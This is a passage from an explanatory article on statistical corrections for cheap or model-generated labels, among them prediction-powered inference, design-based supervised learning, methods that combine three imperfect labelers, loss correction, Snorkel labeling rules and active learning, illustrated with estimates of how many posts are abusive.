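where *N* is the number of items with only a cheap label, *n* is the number of trusted labels, *Y* is the trusted label and *f* is the cheap one. In the example, λ is 0.54 and the standard error falls to 1.4 points, which the expert would need about 845 labels to match. This is a worthwhile gain from the same data. But even with an unlimited number of cheap labels, the standard error would stay at about 1.35 points, because the 500 trusted labels limit how well anyone can measure the model's mistakes.

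Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each group. In the earlier example, the average error was −5 points for one group and −15 for the other. Subtracting 10 points from both would leave the false gap unchanged. Researchers therefore need enough trusted labels from each group they want to compare, which is often what makes the work expensive.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for studies that use text labels in a regression. They train a model on the trusted labels to predict what the expert would say, using the cheap label and other features. They then give every text a corrected label,

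*g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is the prediction and *Y* is the expert's label. *R* is 1 if the expert labeled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the expert would receive it. A text the expert never saw keeps its predicted label. If the expert saw 1 in 20 texts, each error found counts 20 times, once for that text and 19 times for texts that nobody checked. The corrected labels can be well above 1 or below 0, so they are useless for judging one text, but they give the right average.

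Because the formula uses *π*, researchers can check some kinds of text more often than others. Suppose *g* is the language model's own label, and the expert reviews a random 300 of the 3,000 posts that the model flagged and a random 175 of the 7,000 it didn't. The expert finds 120 false alarms, which represent 1,200 among all the flagged posts, and 5 misses, which represent 200 among the rest. The estimate is 3,000 − 1,200 + 200 = 2,000 abusive posts, again 20%. Its standard error is about 1.3 points, with 475 trusted labels instead of 500. Ignoring the unequal odds of review would give a wrong estimate of 39%, because 185 of the 475 reviewed posts were abusive.

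The sample must be random because the checked items have to represent the unchecked ones. Some items can be more likely to be picked than others, but the researcher has to know each item's chance, and none can be zero. An expert who reviewed only flagged posts would find the false alarms but none of the misses, and would estimate 18%. If the expert reviewed posts that users had reported, the researcher couldn't apply the formula because nobody would know each post's chance of being picked. Meta had this problem when it studied scam accounts, since the experts' labels came from a queue of suspicious cases.

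Egami and colleagues tested their method on labels from Flan-UL2, a language model from Google. They used 100 trusted labels to estimate how common each category was in sets of about 500 texts. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, for three of the tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of the model's labels | 95% intervals that contained the truth, uncorrected | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, trusted labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
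|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotions | 70% | 67% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxic language | 57% | 0% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

After correction, between 94% and 96% of the confidence intervals contained the true value in all three tasks. The gain in precision over using the trusted labels alone was modest for misinformation and almost zero for toxic language, where the model was little better than chance. For emotions, the uncorrected estimates were the closest on average because the model's errors nearly canceled out. However, a researcher could not have known this without trusted labels, and a third of their confidence intervals still missed the true value.

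### Whether the corrections are worth using

The two methods have similar theoretical guarantees, but these apply to large samples. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared the methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), using logistic regressions on four datasets of English and German text, with cheap labels from four models. Prediction-powered inference came closer to the right answer than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning did better still on average, but on one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the 100 that sufficed for a simple percentage may be too few for a regression.

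Baumann and colleagues found corrections less useful. Corrections reduced false findings to about the intended 5%, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and model labels without correction. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the corrections. The uncorrected mixture detected more differences partly because its estimates were overconfident, and it produced false findings at least 30% of the time. However, the corrections did no better overall than human labels alone. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

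The two studies may disagree because they used different measures. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the right answer, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often estimates fell on the right side of the significance cut-off, across many more tasks. A team with a random trusted sample doesn't have to resolve this disagreement first. It can calculate the standard error with and without the proxy labels, and drop them if they don't reduce it.

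Every correction inherits the errors in the trusted labels. Showing experts the model's answers first can introduce such errors. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment with 350 annotators doing subjective tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the mix of labels and made the model look more accurate. They felt more confident but worked no faster. In the example with 500 posts, an expert who accepted half of the model's mistakes would find an average error of −5 points instead of −10, and the corrected estimate would be 25%. Experts should therefore label the trusted sample without seeing the model's labels.

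Even careful experts make mistakes, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the correction to account for them. Annotators label a random sample, and a more reliable process labels a smaller random sample within it, with known selection probabilities at both stages. The smaller sample corrects for errors in the annotators' labels, which then correct for errors in the model's labels.

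### Three imperfect labels in place of a trusted one

Some teams can't get any trusted labels. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) instead use three or more imperfect labels, such as answers from three language models. Their method builds on Dawid and Skene's, which infers annotators' error rates from how often they agree.

Error rates are enough to correct an average, as with the randomly flipped labels in the first section. The language model in the earlier example flagged 90% of abusive posts and 15% of the others, so if it flags 30% of all posts, (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%, are abusive. Counting each flagged post as (1 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 1.13, and each unflagged post as (0 − 0.15) / 0.75, or −0.2, gives the same result. Both numbers are wrong for any single post, but their average over many posts is correct, and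 a researcher can use them in a regression.

Since the method has to estimate the error rates, they will be slightly off. To limit the damage, Egami and Shin convert all three labels in this way and combine the results, *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, into

*M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃.

Suppose that, for abusive posts, each converted label averages 1 + *e* instead of 1, where *e* is a small error. If we ignore terms in *e*² and *e*³, the pairs add up to 3 + 6*e* and the last term subtracts 2 + 6*e*. The *e* terms cancel, leaving 1, the right answer.

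Without trusted labels, the method has to assume that, among items with the same true label and the same observed features, one labeler's mistake does not make another's more likely. The features can include a text's length, its language and a numerical summary of its content. The assumption allows all three models to make more mistakes on long posts, as long as length is one of the features. But if they all misread the same kind of irony and no feature captures it, the method will overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

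With exactly three yes-or-no labels, the data can't test this assumption. The shares of the eight possible answer combinations must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers. The method needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns, which are the true share of "yes" and two error rates for each labeler. A fourth labeler gives 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, which leaves six for testing. Failing the test is evidence against the assumption, but passing doesn't prove it.

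Egami and Shin tried the method on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 labeled whether each complaint accused local officials of wrongdoing. Experts had also labeled every complaint, so the right answer was known. When the researchers relied on a single model's labels, 15% to 57% of the 95% intervals contained that answer. Their method raised this to 86%, and design-based supervised learning with 500 trusted labels reached 98%.

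This is a big improvement for a method that uses no trusted labels, but its intervals still missed the true value about one time in seven instead of one in twenty. Two of the three models came from the same company, although the paper advises using different model families because related models tend to share mistakes. More varied labelers might give better results. Egami and Shin recommend collecting even a few trusted labels when the assumption is in serious doubt. A team can then use their method to produce the cheap labels and use the trusted ones to correct them in the usual way.

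### Training with known error rates

A developer who wants to remove abusive posts needs to know which posts are abusive, and a corrected percentage doesn't show that. Loss correction uses the labeler's error rates during training. Normally, training software compares the model's probability that a post is abusive, *p*, with the label. Loss correction first converts *p* into the probability that the labeler would flag the post, which is 0.15 + 0.75*p* in the example, and compares that with the label. The model that best fits the flags then has the right values of *p*.

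Without the correction, the model would learn to predict 15% for posts that are certainly harmless and 90% for posts that are certainly abusive. The predictions would still rank the posts correctly, so this may not matter much. It matters more when the labeler makes one kind of error much more often than the other and the developer uses a fixed cut-off. If a labeler misses 60% of abusive posts and raises no false alarms, the uncorrected probabilities will never exceed 40%, and a system that removes posts above 50% will remove nothing.

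Loss correction with a single pair of error rates handles only random label error. In the example with two groups, the labeler could catch 90% of abuse in both groups but wrongly flag 9% of harmless posts in one and 21% in the other. Training with the average false alarm rate of 15% would teach the model that harmless posts in the second group have about an 8% chance of being abusive. Using each group's rates would fix this, but the developer has to know which groups to separate and have enough trusted labels in each.

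The prediction step in design-based supervised learning is more flexible, because a developer can train a model on the trusted labels and include the proxy label as a feature. The model can then learn, for example, that a flag is weaker evidence of abuse when the post contains certain slang. This can correct label bias, but only the kinds that show up in the trusted sample. If 100 of the 500 trusted posts are abusive, only a handful of those may be in a given dialect, which is too few to learn from. Without trusted labels, leaving out features is sometimes a better option, as in the arrest and cost examples.

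### Writing rules in place of labels

Experts can also write down how they decide as rules, so that software can label thousands of items at once. Snorkel, a system that began at Stanford University, combines such rules. One rule might label a post abusive if it contains a word from a list of slurs, and another might label it not abusive if it thanks somebody. A rule can also leave a post unlabeled, and most rules will do so for most posts.

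Snorkel estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, much as Dawid and Skene did for people, and calculates the probability that each post is abusive. Suppose abusive and harmless posts are equally common, and a rule with 90% accuracy labels a post abusive while an independent rule with 60% accuracy labels it harmless. The odds that it is abusive are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6), or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. The developer then trains an ordinary model with these probabilities as labels. That model can use every word in a post, so it can also classify posts that none of the rules covered.

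Labeling rules are easy to change. Ebrahimi and colleagues had to add newly labeled tweets every few days as the election campaign progressed, whereas a team using rules could edit a few rules and relabel everything. A question to a language model can also serve as a rule.

Combining rules also deals mainly with random error, because it reduces the mistakes that individual rules make independently. If several rules rely on lists of offensive words, they will all flag people who use a slur about themselves in a friendly way. Because the rules agree, Snorkel will rate them as accurate, and the final model will learn to flag those people. Specifying in Snorkel that the rules are related stops it from counting them as separate evidence, but it won't reveal that they are wrong. Someone has to label a random sample of posts by hand to find that out.

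### Choosing which items to label next

If trusted labels are expensive, a developer can use active learning to try to choose the items whose labels will improve the model most. The developer trains a model on a few labeled items, asks an expert to label the items with the least certain predictions, retrains the model and repeats the process.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,000 posts are ordered from mildest to harshest, and every post beyond some unknown point is abusive. Asking the expert about the middle post eliminates half of the possible cut-off points, and asking about the middle of the remaining half eliminates half of those, so about ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. But if the expert gets the first answer wrong, the search continues in the wrong half. Active learning doesn't correct random error or label bias. It depends on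 the expert's labels being right, even though the items that confuse a model are often hard for people too.

It can also overlook label bias. If a model wrongly classifies posts in a dialect as abusive with high confidence, the expert won't be shown those posts and can't correct the error. And if the developer always picks the least certain items, the others have no chance of selection, so the expert's labels can't be used to correct an estimate for the whole collection.

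One solution is to choose difficult items more often while giving every item some chance of being chosen. Baumann and colleagues tested a version of this called confidence-driven inference. It predicts where a language model is likely to be wrong, sends more of those texts to people for labeling, and mixes in 10% chosen uniformly at random. Because it records each text's chance of being selected, it can correct for the uneven selection, and it kept false findings to about 5% with 100 human labels. Overall, though, how the researchers chose the texts mattered much less than whether they used the human labels to correct the estimate.
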